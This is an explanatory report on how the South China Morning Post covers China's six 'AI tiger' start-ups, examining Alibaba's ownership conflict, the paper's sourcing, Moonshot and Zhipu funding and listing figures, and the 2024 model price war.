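# The South China Morning Post's reporting on China's "AI tigers"

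## Who are the "AI tigers", and how does the Post report on them?

The "AI tigers" are six Chinese start-ups that build large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language and computer code. They are Zhipu AI (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. The South China Morning Post ("the Post"), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, is one of the steadiest sources on them for people who don't read Chinese. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, owns the Post, holds shares in several of the six and develops models that compete with theirs.

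### From four companies to six

In April 2024 the Post's list had only four names. Ben Jiang reported in *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'* that a new round of fundraising had placed Baichuan alongside Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax as AI "unicorns", start-ups valued at more than US$1 billion. A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company when they buy part of it, so unicorn status reflected investors' appetite and only indirectly the quality of a company's models. According to Jiang, the nickname was already used in China to distinguish the newcomers from four "old" AI dragons: SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk Technology and Yitu Technology. Those firms had worked mostly on recognising faces and images.

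The two generations of companies share some of their people. Yan Junjie was a vice-president of SenseTime before he founded MiniMax, as TechNode (2026) noted when MiniMax went public. Yin Qi, a co-founder of Megvii, became chairman of StepFun in January 2026, and most of StepFun's core algorithm team also came from Megvii, according to Huxiu's *阶跃星辰* (2026), a long account of StepFun on a Chinese business site.

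The list grew from four companies to six. In December 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, listed five "AI Tigers", adding 01.AI to the Post's four but leaving out StepFun (ITIF, 2024). A few weeks later Caixin (2025), a Chinese business magazine, wrote of "Six Little Tigers", including StepFun, and said four of them had valuations above 20 billion yuan. Those four, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan and Moonshot, were the companies on the Post's first list. TechNode (2025), which covers Chinese technology in English, named the same six and converted the figure to US$2.7 billion. The membership has not changed since then; KrASIA's *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* named the same six in 2026.

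DeepSeek is not among the tigers, which puzzles many newcomers because its models became far more famous in January 2025 than anything the tigers had made. DeepSeek grew out of a quantitative trading firm that financed its research, so in 2024 it had no venture capital round or valuation for journalists to quote. In September 2026, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* put DeepSeek's value at around US$74 billion, above Moonshot's and Zhipu's. DeepSeek would now pass the Post's original test many times over, but it is still not a tiger. The label reflects which companies were raising money from outside investors in 2024, so it is a poor guide to which companies lead Chinese AI now.

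The term also doesn't cover the large internet companies, which build models on a different budget. KrASIA, citing Reuters, reported that ByteDance planned to spend more than 160 billion yuan (US$23.4 billion) on AI procurement in 2026.

| Company | Founder | Founded | Main models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie, Zhang Peng | 2019 | GLM | Listed in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026 |
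| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Late 2021 | abab and M series; Hailuo for video | Listed in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026 |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | 2023 | Kimi | Private; reportedly filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan | 2023 | Baichuan series | Private; concentrates on medicine |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | April 2023 | Step series | Private; has reportedly suspended its Hong Kong listing |
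| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | 2023 | Yi series | Private; sells applications to businesses |

The last column mixes established facts with reports. Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares are publicly traded, and Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) and TechNode covered their first days of trading. Moonshot's application for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, is confidential, so there is no public document to check. The news came from LatePost, a Chinese outlet, and The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* repeated it with credit. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) kept "reportedly" in its headline. Sacra, a research site for investors, gives the first quarter of 2027 as the planned date of the IPO.

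StepFun's entry is the newest and the least settled. In late November, Huxiu still described the company as going ahead with its listing. According to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes (*#階躍星辰 新聞*), Reuters reported on 4 December that StepFun had suspended the plan after an anti-corruption investigation brought down Shanghai's Communist Party secretary.

All six companies are young, even for this industry. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) reported that the firms in the Hurun Report's 2025 ranking of China's top 50 AI companies were 12 years old on average, and that the youngest were Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun, all founded in 2023. The six once competed for places in the same model rankings. According to Huxiu, they were in quite different businesses by late 2026, when Moonshot sold developers access to its models and StepFun had started to make its own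 phone.

### The newspaper and its owner

Alibaba announced in December 2015 that it would buy the Post, and paid US$266 million for the paper and its sister publications. The purchase raised concern because Alibaba's business depends on the goodwill of the Chinese government, and the Post had a long record of reporting on matters that mainland newspapers could not touch. Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, argued that Western news organisations had a distorted view of China and that the Post could offer something different, but this did not reassure everyone. He also promised readers that editors in the newsroom, not the company's board, would make daily editorial decisions.

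In March 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing wanted Alibaba to give up media holdings, including the Post, because it was concerned about the group's influence over public opinion. Alibaba kept the Post, and the paper still tells readers who owns it. Two stories in its *Eddie Wu Yongming* feed, which collects its coverage of Alibaba's chief executive, show the two usual forms of this disclosure. The story from 8 April 2026 uses a separate sentence, "Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post." The one from 20 March uses a clause, "Alibaba, which owns the South China Morning Post".

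Alibaba owns the Post, and its investments in at least five of the six AI tigers (Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI) add to the conflict of interest. It held about 36 per cent of Moonshot, according to its annual report for the year to March 2024, though later funding rounds will have diluted that stake. China Money Network still counted Alibaba among Moonshot's investors in September 2026, alongside its rival Tencent, which is also StepFun's best-known backer. Alibaba also competes with Moonshot and Zhipu for developers through Qwen, its family of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The Post reported in January 2026 that Qwen had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models.

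The Post's owner, Alibaba, holds shares in Moonshot and also competes with it. Alibaba gains as an investor if Moonshot looks valuable, but as the maker of Qwen it gains if Moonshot looks second-best. A reader who expects bias in the Post's coverage therefore cannot predict its direction, and a flattering or harsh story about a tiger is little evidence of bias.

The paper's answer to the conflict is editorial independence, as Tsai said in 2015, together with the line of disclosure. Disclosure is useful, but the standard line, as worded in those two stories, covers only who owns the paper. Someone reading about a Moonshot funding round also needs to know that the paper's owner owns part of the start-up, and has to know this already if the reporter doesn't mention it.

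It is hard to establish whether Alibaba's ownership has changed the Post's technology coverage, and there seems to be no published study of the question. One well-known dispute about the paper's independence under Alibaba concerned politics. In July 2017 the Post withdrew a column by Shirley Yam about an investor's links to a close aide of President Xi Jinping, and Yam resigned. The dispute is a reason for caution about stories involving the Chinese leadership, but it is little evidence of how the paper handles a comparison of chatbots.

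Two stories from March 2026 offer a small sample of how the Post covers Alibaba, its owner. On 19 March it reported that Alibaba had missed its quarterly earnings estimates. The headline mentioned the miss, but after the company's target of US$100 billion in yearly revenue from cloud and AI. A day later, the Post reported in a headline that a preview version of a new Qwen model ranked ahead of its Chinese peers and behind its US rivals. Both headlines summarise mixed news fairly. The second story's opening sentence, however, describes the model as "solidifying its position as China's leader", in the reporter's own voice and without quoting anyone. One good leaderboard placing is not enough to support that claim, especially when the losers include companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu. Still, technology reporters everywhere write sentences like this about companies that do not own their papers.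 To show that ownership affects the coverage, someone would have to compare how the Post and a paper with a different owner covered many of the same launches.

### Where the stories come from

The Post's articles on the AI tigers draw on four kinds of source, which deserve different amounts of trust.

The Post's most valuable reports are its own scoops. In May 2026 it reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot had told shareholders it would take apart its offshore structure to list in Hong Kong. Like many Chinese technology firms, Moonshot had a parent company in the Cayman Islands, in which foreigners could buy shares, while the business itself was in mainland China. The parent controlled the business through contracts instead of owning it, an arrangement called a variable interest entity (VIE). The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for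 HK listing* credited the news to the Post and reported that Beijing had made clear it was unlikely to grant Moonshot an exemption.

Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), dated 19 May, soon confirmed the Post's report. It cited Bloomberg's own unnamed sources, who described an email that Moonshot had sent to shareholders that week. By September, The Information was treating the overhaul as already done, so the Post was right on the substance. However, Alibaba, which owns the Post, is also a Moonshot shareholder. Nothing suggests that the Post got the story from Alibaba, and Bloomberg obtained the same information without having Alibaba as an owner. But readers cannot tell where an unnamed source works, which matters here because Alibaba has a stake in both companies.

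The Post often adds its own reporting to stories that other newsrooms broke. On 8 June 2026, Jiang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China's AI race intensifies* that Moonshot wanted to raise between US$1 billion and US$2 billion. The article credited Bloomberg with breaking the story that day and added two sources, a person familiar with the matter and a post on the messaging app WeChat by HF Capital, the deal's financial adviser. HF Capital wrote that the target valuation was roughly 50 per cent above the US$20 billion of the previous round, but later removed the details.

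The WeChat post is better evidence than it may seem, because it came from a named firm that worked on the transaction. But the firm also wants the round to succeed, and a target is only what the seller hopes to get. Jiang accordingly writes that Moonshot "is seeking" the money and that the round "could" value it at US$30 billion. Readers who remember only the headline figure will lose the distinction between a target and a completed deal.

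The Post's reports on company announcements need the most care. *China's StepFun beats Apple and OpenAI to 'world's first AI phone'* (Chang, 2026), published on 14 July 2026, covers the unveiling of a smartphone built around an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in other apps on the user's behalf. The title above the article says StepFun claims to have unveiled the world's first AI smartphone. The title for sharing on social media says StepFun beat Apple and OpenAI to it, with only the words "world's first AI phone" in quotation marks. This second title presents the victory as fact, but the victory is doubtful for two reasons. StepFun unveiled the phone in July but, by Huxiu's account, did not formally launch it until October, at 3,999 yuan. ByteDance and the handset maker ZTE had also released a phone with a built-in agent in December 2025, so "first" depends on the definition of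 an AI phone, which StepFun was free to choose. Another outlet, cnyes, also ran the story under a headline about beating OpenAI.

Finally, the Post takes some figures from Chinese media. In the article that introduced the four tigers, Jiang attributed Baichuan's valuation of about US$1.8 billion to "several outlets" and added that the company had told the Post of "discrepancies" in local reports about the amount it had raised. The article gives no corrected figure. A tiger had to be valued above US$1 billion, so Baichuan's place on the original list depended on a valuation the company had not confirmed. This mattered little by January 2025, when Caixin put Baichuan's valuation above 20 billion yuan, well over the threshold.

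One article can mix several of these. *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026), a one-minute read from 22 July, takes the timetable for closing the current round from a single unnamed person and the US$50 billion target for the next one from Bloomberg. It attributes the hint of a listing within six months to "several media reports", and for the offshore structure it links back to the Post's own scoop in May. The headline ends in the singular "source", which is accurate for the first claim but doesn't cover the others.

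## What did the Post report about the companies' money, and was it right?

Most of the Post's figures on the tigers' money are accurate. Its numbers for Zhipu, which is publicly traded, match official filings. For Moonshot, which is private, the Post accurately reported what the company was asking investors to pay, but the round closed at a higher price than the paper's source expected. The coverage looks weaker after the boom. The Post followed Zhipu's shares closely in June and early July 2026 but seems to have paid less attention later, when they lost most of their value.

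### Private money

Until January 2026, all six companies relied on private investment. Reports of a funding round usually give the amount raised and a valuation, which is either pre-money (the company's value before the new investment) or post-money (that value plus the new cash). If investors put US$1 billion into a company valued at US$4 billion pre-money, they own a fifth of a company valued at US$5 billion post-money.

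The Chinese financial portal JRJ (金融界) reports in *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026) that within two months of its founding in April 2023, Moonshot had raised more than US$200 million from investors including Sequoia China and ZhenFund, at a post-money valuation of US$300 million. Those figures would mean the investors bought more than two-thirds of the company, which is unlikely, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

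The figures for the next round are easier to believe. In February 2024 Alibaba led an investment of more than US$1 billion that valued the company at US$2.5 billion, including the new money. The investment would equal about 40 per cent of the company, which fits the stake of about 36 per cent in Alibaba's annual report if Alibaba supplied most of it. Tencent and the venture firm Gaorong invested in May at a valuation of US$3 billion.

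The other tigers raised money from similar investors. Alibaba and Tencent both backed Zhipu, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025) noted. Alibaba also led a round of about US$600 million for MiniMax in March 2024, at a reported valuation of US$2.5 billion. Baichuan raised 5 billion yuan that July, partly from state-backed funds in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

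StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI still have no share price. StepFun announced a funding round of more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026. The valuation usually given for Baichuan, 20 billion yuan, is from 2024, and 01.AI's valuation of more than US$1 billion is from late 2023. Both are too old to treat as current.

### The Hong Kong listings

Zhipu sold 37.42 million shares at HK$116.20 each when it went public on 8 January 2026, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). That comes to HK$4.35 billion, which matches the figure from Zhipu's law firm, Linklaters (2026). After costs, the company kept HK$4.17 billion.

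Caixin (2025) had reported a larger sum before the listing, around HK$5 billion from up to 43 million shares. The difference is 15 per cent, the usual size of the option that lets banks sell extra shares if demand is strong. The banks seem to have used this option, because Zhipu had about 5.6 million more shares in June than on its first day of trading. Both sums are therefore defensible, since the larger one includes the extra shares.

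In June, Jiang wrote in the Post that Zhipu's and MiniMax's debuts had attracted strong investor demand. That is fair, but on Zhipu's first day its shares briefly slipped to HK$116.10, just under the offer price, before closing at HK$131.50. The closing price valued the company at HK$57.89 billion, as Wang (2026) reported in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*.

Investors in Zhipu were buying a small business with large losses. Its revenue rose from 125 million yuan in 2023 to 312 million in 2024 and 724 million in 2025, according to 金融界's *刚刚，智谱股价跌近28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (2026). Its net losses grew from 788 million yuan to 2.96 billion and then 4.70 billion over the same years. In 2025 it lost about six and a half yuan for every yuan of sales. The shares still rose by as much as 35 per cent in a day after the annual results, according to China Daily's *Zhipu gains $14b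 value after AI fever override loss* (2026).

TMTPost's *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong* recounts that MiniMax went public at HK$165 a share, a day after Zhipu, and rose more on its first day. It raised about HK$4.8 billion. Its 2025 accounts are easy to misread because they show a net loss of about US$1.87 billion on revenue of about US$79 million.

Most of that loss was an accounting charge. Before the IPO, MiniMax's investors held preferred shares, which they could convert into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, make the company buy back. Accounting rules treat such shares as a debt, which grows when the company becomes more valuable. MiniMax therefore had to record its rising valuation as a loss, although no cash left the company. Its adjusted loss, which leaves out this charge and smaller items such as pay in shares, was about US$250 million,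 still three times its revenue. This figure is a much better guide to what the business cost to run. The charge also ends with the IPO, when the preferred shares become ordinary ones.

### Moonshot: from US$4.3 billion to US$50 billion

Moonshot's valuation rose more than tenfold in nine months. It was US$4.3 billion at the end of December 2025, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). Three funding rounds in January and February took it from US$10 billion to US$18 billion, according to *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资 正推进明年第一季度赴港上市* (2026), from the financial portal East Money (东方财富网). In May, Moonshot raised about US$2 billion more. Its newer investors include the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO,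 Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

The Post reported a target of US$30 billion on 8 June. On 22 July, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, Jiang wrote that the round was "set to close" at that price. The line under the headline made the stronger claim that the company "closes" it. On the same day Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, gave Bloomberg's figure of US$31.5 billion.

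A week later Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had closed the round at a valuation of US$35 billion, after raising US$3.5 billion instead of the US$1–2 billion it first wanted. ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Moonshot next sought a pre-money valuation of US$50 billion. In October Bloomberg reported that it had completed that round, its last private one, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026).

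| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Pre-money or post-money? | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Just over US$20 billion | Post-money | TechNode |
| 8 June | US$30 billion, a target | Pre-money in TechNode; no label in the Post | TechNode; Jiang |
| 22 July | US$30 billion, about to close | No label | Jiang |
| 22 July | US$31.5 billion, about to close | No label | Dina, citing Bloomberg |
| 29 July | US$35 billion, closed | Post-money, judging by the arithmetic | Bloomberg |
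| 29 July | US$50 billion, a target | Pre-money | Bloomberg |
| 6 October | About US$50 billion, closed | No label | Bloomberg, via 凤凰网 |

The difference between pre-money and post-money valuations explains the small rise from US$18 billion to US$20 billion. The May round raised about US$2 billion, so the company without the new cash was still valued at about US$18 billion, and earlier investors' shares had hardly gained since February. If TechNode is right that the next valuation, US$30 billion, was a pre-money figure, new investors were paying about 50 per cent more per share than in May. The rise from US$35 billion to US$50 billion was another real increase, of about 43 per cent.

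The July figures are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg's first figure, US$31.5 billion, could be either post-money or pre-money. It equals the Post's US$30 billion plus US$1.5 billion of new money, which would make it post-money. It also equals the final US$35 billion minus the US$3.5 billion that Moonshot raised, which would make it pre-money. 东方财富网 calls it pre-money, though it also counts June and July as two separate rounds where Bloomberg describes one. DoNews' *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026) labels the US$35 billion post-money, but an AI model wrote that item, so the arithmetic is better evidence.

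Moonshot most likely raised its asking price during the round, from US$30 billion to US$31.5 billion, and then accepted far more money than planned. If so, the Post's July figure was US$1.5 billion too low as a pre-money valuation and US$5 billion too low as a post-money one. The June report was accurate about the target. In July the Post relied on one person describing a deal that was still open, and didn't say whether its figure was pre-money or post-money.

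The "$45.2 billion" in the reprinted headline is in Singapore dollars and equals US$35 billion, so the apparent gap between the two figures is only a difference in currency.

### Moonshot's plan to go public

In July Bloomberg reported that Moonshot could list within six months (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, 2026). According to Bloomberg's sources, Moonshot had asked its shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing. Its annual recurring revenue, roughly the latest month's subscription income multiplied by twelve, had reached US$300 million in June. Even on this generous measure, the US$35 billion valuation was more than 100 times sales.

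In early August an insider denied that Moonshot would file that month, according to TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The denial was only just correct, because news that Moonshot had filed confidentially came on 2 September.

Eight days later the Post had its own scoop, reporting that Moonshot was considering a second listing in Shanghai. It cited two people familiar with the matter. *Chinese AI firm Moonshot to explore dual Hong Kong and Shanghai IPOs* (Reuters, 2026) and *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) repeated the claim but credited it to the Post, so they don't confirm it.

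DoNews gave a fuller account of the Post's report, in which the sources cited weak prices for AI shares in Hong Kong and a long queue of applicants there. They also said Moonshot had not finished dismantling its offshore structure, so the overhaul may have taken longer than The Information had implied a week earlier.

By October Moonshot planned to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 and raise up to US$5 billion, compared with US$3 billion in the September reports. Bloomberg's sources cautioned that the timing could change. Moonshot had chosen Bank of America to coordinate the sale, with CICC, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs as sponsors, according to 金融界. That seems to be the latest news as of early December, and the Shanghai listing remains only a possibility.

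### Zhipu: HK$1 trillion and back

On the morning of 22 June, Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that Zhipu's market value had passed HK$1 trillion (US$128 billion) as its shares jumped by as much as 42 per cent to HK$2,980. Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI's Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026) confirmed both numbers the next day and added the closing price, HK$2,410. With about 446 million shares, Zhipu was worth about HK$1.33 trillion at the morning's peak and HK$1.07 trillion at the close.

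Zhipu's share price had been swinging wildly for weeks. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that it fell from HK$1,993 on 29 May to HK$1,097 by 12 June. MiniMax fell further over the same two weeks, by 53 per cent. Ten days after 12 June, Zhipu's price had more than doubled. Its first lock-up, a period after an IPO during which certain investors may not sell, ended in early July.

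Zhipu used its high share price to raise money. *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reported on 9 July that Zhipu was offering selected investors 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, to raise HK$31.4 billion. Linklaters confirmed the sum when the sale closed four days later. The Post's headline was accurate that morning, when the shares rose to HK$1,989, but they were already a third below their June peak. On 17 July they fell 28 per cent to HK$1,107, which left the new investors with a loss of about 30 per cent within a week of the sale closing.

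In September, Zhipu sold another 22 million shares at HK$714 and issued 20.1 billion yuan of convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a fixed price. It had already spent all the money from its IPO and nearly 35 per cent of the money it raised in July, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026). (Yicai dates the HK$2,980 peak to 26 June, which must be a mistake, because the Post had already reported that price on the 22nd.) Zhipu also plans to sell shares in Shanghai, according to its June filing, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026).

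At mid-morning on 24 November the shares cost HK$329.40, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). Zhipu's monthly return to the exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 487,588,090 shares. Multiplying the two gives a market value of about HK$161 billion (roughly US$21 billion), 85 per cent less than at the close on 22 June. The figure is rough because 46 per cent of the shares are unlisted and have no market price of their own.

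Zhipu did not split its shares. A split would have invalidated the comparison, because splitting each share into ten cuts the price to a tenth without changing the company's value. 东方财富网's *智谱市值跌破6000亿港元* (2026) gives a price of HK$1,338 and a market value of HK$596.5 billion on 5 June, which imply 445.8 million shares. The sales in July and September account for all the shares added since then.

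Zhipu was still expensive after this fall. The Bamboo Works' *From scarcity to execution* calculated that Zhipu's market value at its May peak was more than 1,000 times its 2025 revenue. In late November the multiple was still about 190, and the shares cost nearly three times the IPO price. But the fall creates two problems. Zhipu's bondholders can convert their bonds at HK$892.50 a share, far above the current price of HK$329, so unless the price recovers Zhipu will have to repay or refinance 20 billion yuan in September 2027. Zhipu is also now worth less than half the US$50 billion at which private investors recently valued Moonshot, which will make that valuation harder to justify when Moonshot sells shares to the public.

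The Post did warn readers about prices. On 11 June, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reported that technology executives and investors thought Chinese AI companies looked increasingly overvalued. One executive it quoted worked for Alibaba's cloud business, and the Post disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The warning looked badly timed eleven days later, when Zhipu passed HK$1 trillion, but it looked sound by November. However, it was a general opinion about the sector and did not indicate when prices would fall.

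The Post does report bad news about Zhipu. In February it covered a one-day fall of 23 per cent in the company's shares, which it linked to a shortage of computing power and complaints from users, according to *Zhipu AI's Stock Plunge Exposes China's AI Infrastructure Crisis* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated summary. The Post seems not to have published a comparable article on the much larger slide after June, though one could easily exist in such a large archive. Its July story about soaring shares is out of date, because by late November Zhipu's share price was 83 per cent below the price in that story.

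## What did the price war do, and which companies changed course?

The tigers raised money to train large models and sell access to them. In May 2024 the price of that access collapsed, and eight months later DeepSeek was giving away models as good as theirs. The Post covered both events closely, although it credited ByteDance with starting a price war that DeepSeek and Zhipu had already begun. By late 2026, 01.AI had stopped building large models, Baichuan had turned to medicine, and StepFun was selling a phone. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were still competing.

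### How a price war hurts a start-up

Software developers usually reach a large language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to the model and get an answer. The seller charges by the token, a piece of a word. A thousand tokens make about 750 English words, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises* (2024). Most sellers quote a price per million tokens, and many charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads.

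A large cloud company can afford to sell access to its AI models below cost because customers who come for the models may stay and rent storage and computing power. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* likened the cheap models to a storefront for these other services. A start-up has little else to sell, so it loses customers unless it matches the low price and takes a loss on every request.

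It is not certain that any company was selling below cost in 2024. KrASIA estimated that the big companies could still make a profit at the new prices, and that DeepSeek's parent had a gross margin of over 70 per cent when its servers ran at full capacity. But gross margin leaves out the cost of training the next model, which a start-up also has to pay for.

### May 2024

On 6 May DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million of output, when Baidu was charging 120 yuan for its best-known model. Five days later Zhipu, one of the tigers, cut the price of GLM-3-Turbo by four-fifths. The Post's headline on 15 May described ByteDance as "initiating a price war" with its Doubao models, without mentioning Zhipu's earlier cut. ByteDance was the first of the giants to cut prices, but Yicai's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* dated the start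 of the cuts to 6 May.

The Post was careful to attribute to ByteDance the claim that Doubao cost 99.8 per cent less than OpenAI's GPT-4, writing that the company "touted" the figure. OpenAI had launched the cheaper GPT-4o two days earlier, and Doubao cost about 98 per cent less than that model.

Alibaba answered on 21 May by cutting the prices of nine Qwen models by up to 97 per cent, as Le reported in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*. Baidu made two of its lighter models free within hours. Le's article includes a disclosure that Alibaba owns the Post, and its headline refers to the pressure on start-ups. Fortune (2024) and the Reuters report carried by BusinessLive (2024) also put Alibaba's maximum cut at 97 per cent.

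Suppose a company uses a model to read 10,000 customer documents a day, each 1,000 tokens long, or 300 million tokens in a 30-day month. The table shows the monthly cost of reading them, excluding the cost of the model's replies.

| Date in 2024 | Model | Old price per million tokens | New price per million tokens | Monthly bill at the new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek V2 | New model | 1 yuan | 300 yuan |
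| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 yuan | 1 yuan | 300 yuan |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro | New model | 0.8 yuan | 240 yuan |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 yuan | 0.5 yuan | 150 yuan |
| 21 May | 01.AI Yi-Large | 20 yuan | 20 yuan | 6,000 yuan |

On 20 May, Alibaba and 01.AI would both have charged this customer 6,000 yuan. A day later, Alibaba would have charged 150 yuan. The models were not equally good, so some customers had reason to pay more, but probably not forty times as much.

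Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, said that day that the company would not join in. Zhipu cut prices again on 5 June, but its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said this was not part of "a simple price war", as TechNode (2024) reported. Even then, GLM-4 cost 100 yuan per million tokens, 125 times as much as Doubao Pro. In China Daily's *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*, Zhang compared cheap models to water and electricity.

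Moonshot's Yang Zhilin told a conference in June that the company did not "blindly get involved in price wars", according to the Global Times. At the same conference, Baichuan's Wang Xiaochuan predicted that low prices would lead many businesses to stop building their own models. He was referring to potential customers, but within months 01.AI also concluded that it should stop building its own.

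### Prices since then

The cuts continued through 2024. In December, ByteDance priced an image-interpreting model 85 per cent below the industry average, according to a Post story reprinted in The Star as *TikTok owner ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024).

Some prices rose in 2026. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 per cent for new customers in February, as Li and Cash (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*. It raised prices again about two months later, when it released GLM-5.1, according to the brokerage site Longport. Alibaba and Baidu raised cloud prices by up to 34 per cent, according to a South China Morning Post headline of 18 March. Sellers were now short of computing power. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reported that Moonshot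 stopped taking new subscribers on 19 July, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3.

By contrast, DeepSeek offered its V4 model at a temporary 75 per cent discount in the spring and cut the price of cached input (text the model has recently processed) by 90 per cent, according to AllMind AI's *Zhipu, Minimax shares sink further as DeepSeek spurs competition concerns*.

In a photo caption for *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026), published on 19 June, the Post wrote that Chinese companies "continue to compete aggressively on price". That was true of DeepSeek, and of the others when compared with American companies. Zhipu's GLM-5 cost US$1 per million input tokens in February, a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. It was also about 93 per cent cheaper than GLM-4 was in June 2024, so the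 2026 price increases reversed only a little of the earlier fall.

Moonshot's prices rose much more. Kimi K2 cost 4 yuan (US$0.56) per million input tokens in July 2025, according to a Post story that The Exchange Asia reprinted as *Chinese AI Firm Moonshot Launches Open-Source Model Kimi K2*. A year later Kimi K3 cost US$3, more than five times as much. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) quoted a China expert who saw K3 as a risky attempt to escape the image of the "cheap alternative". American companies were under pressure by August, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

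### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024. R1, which works through problems in steps before answering, followed in January 2025. Both were open-weight, so any company could run them without paying DeepSeek. The price war had already reduced what the tigers could charge for their models, and now customers could use a comparable model and pay only to run it.

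Fortune (2025) reported that the price war intensified that January, and that Baidu then decided to make its chatbot free. In *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles*, Osawa contrasted DeepSeek's rise with the difficulties of all six tigers. Most of the tigers changed course during the next year, in quite different directions.

### Six companies, six courses

**01.AI** gave up the most. TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that in mid-December 2024 01.AI laid off its teams for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Alibaba then offered the teams jobs. Yicai's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report* (Wu and Lu, 2025) cited sources who said the two companies had agreed on a price for a team of about 60.

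On 6 January, Lee denied any sale. But the next day he told 36Kr that staff had joined a joint laboratory led by Alibaba, and that 01.AI would train nothing larger than its existing Yi-Lightning model. When 36Kr asked whether the staff had been given a choice between the two companies, Lee declined to give details. KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot* has the interview in English. The remaining dispute is whether Alibaba paid 01.AI for the staff who moved. Alibaba was also an investor in 01.AI and owns the Post.

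The Post interviewed Lee itself in March 2025, and The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* summarised the interview. By then 01.AI had gone further and relied entirely on DeepSeek's models, which it adapted for banks, games companies and law firms. An interview with the founder is good evidence of a company's plans, but weaker evidence for Lee's projection that 01.AI would earn as much in the first quarter of 2025 as in all of 2024.

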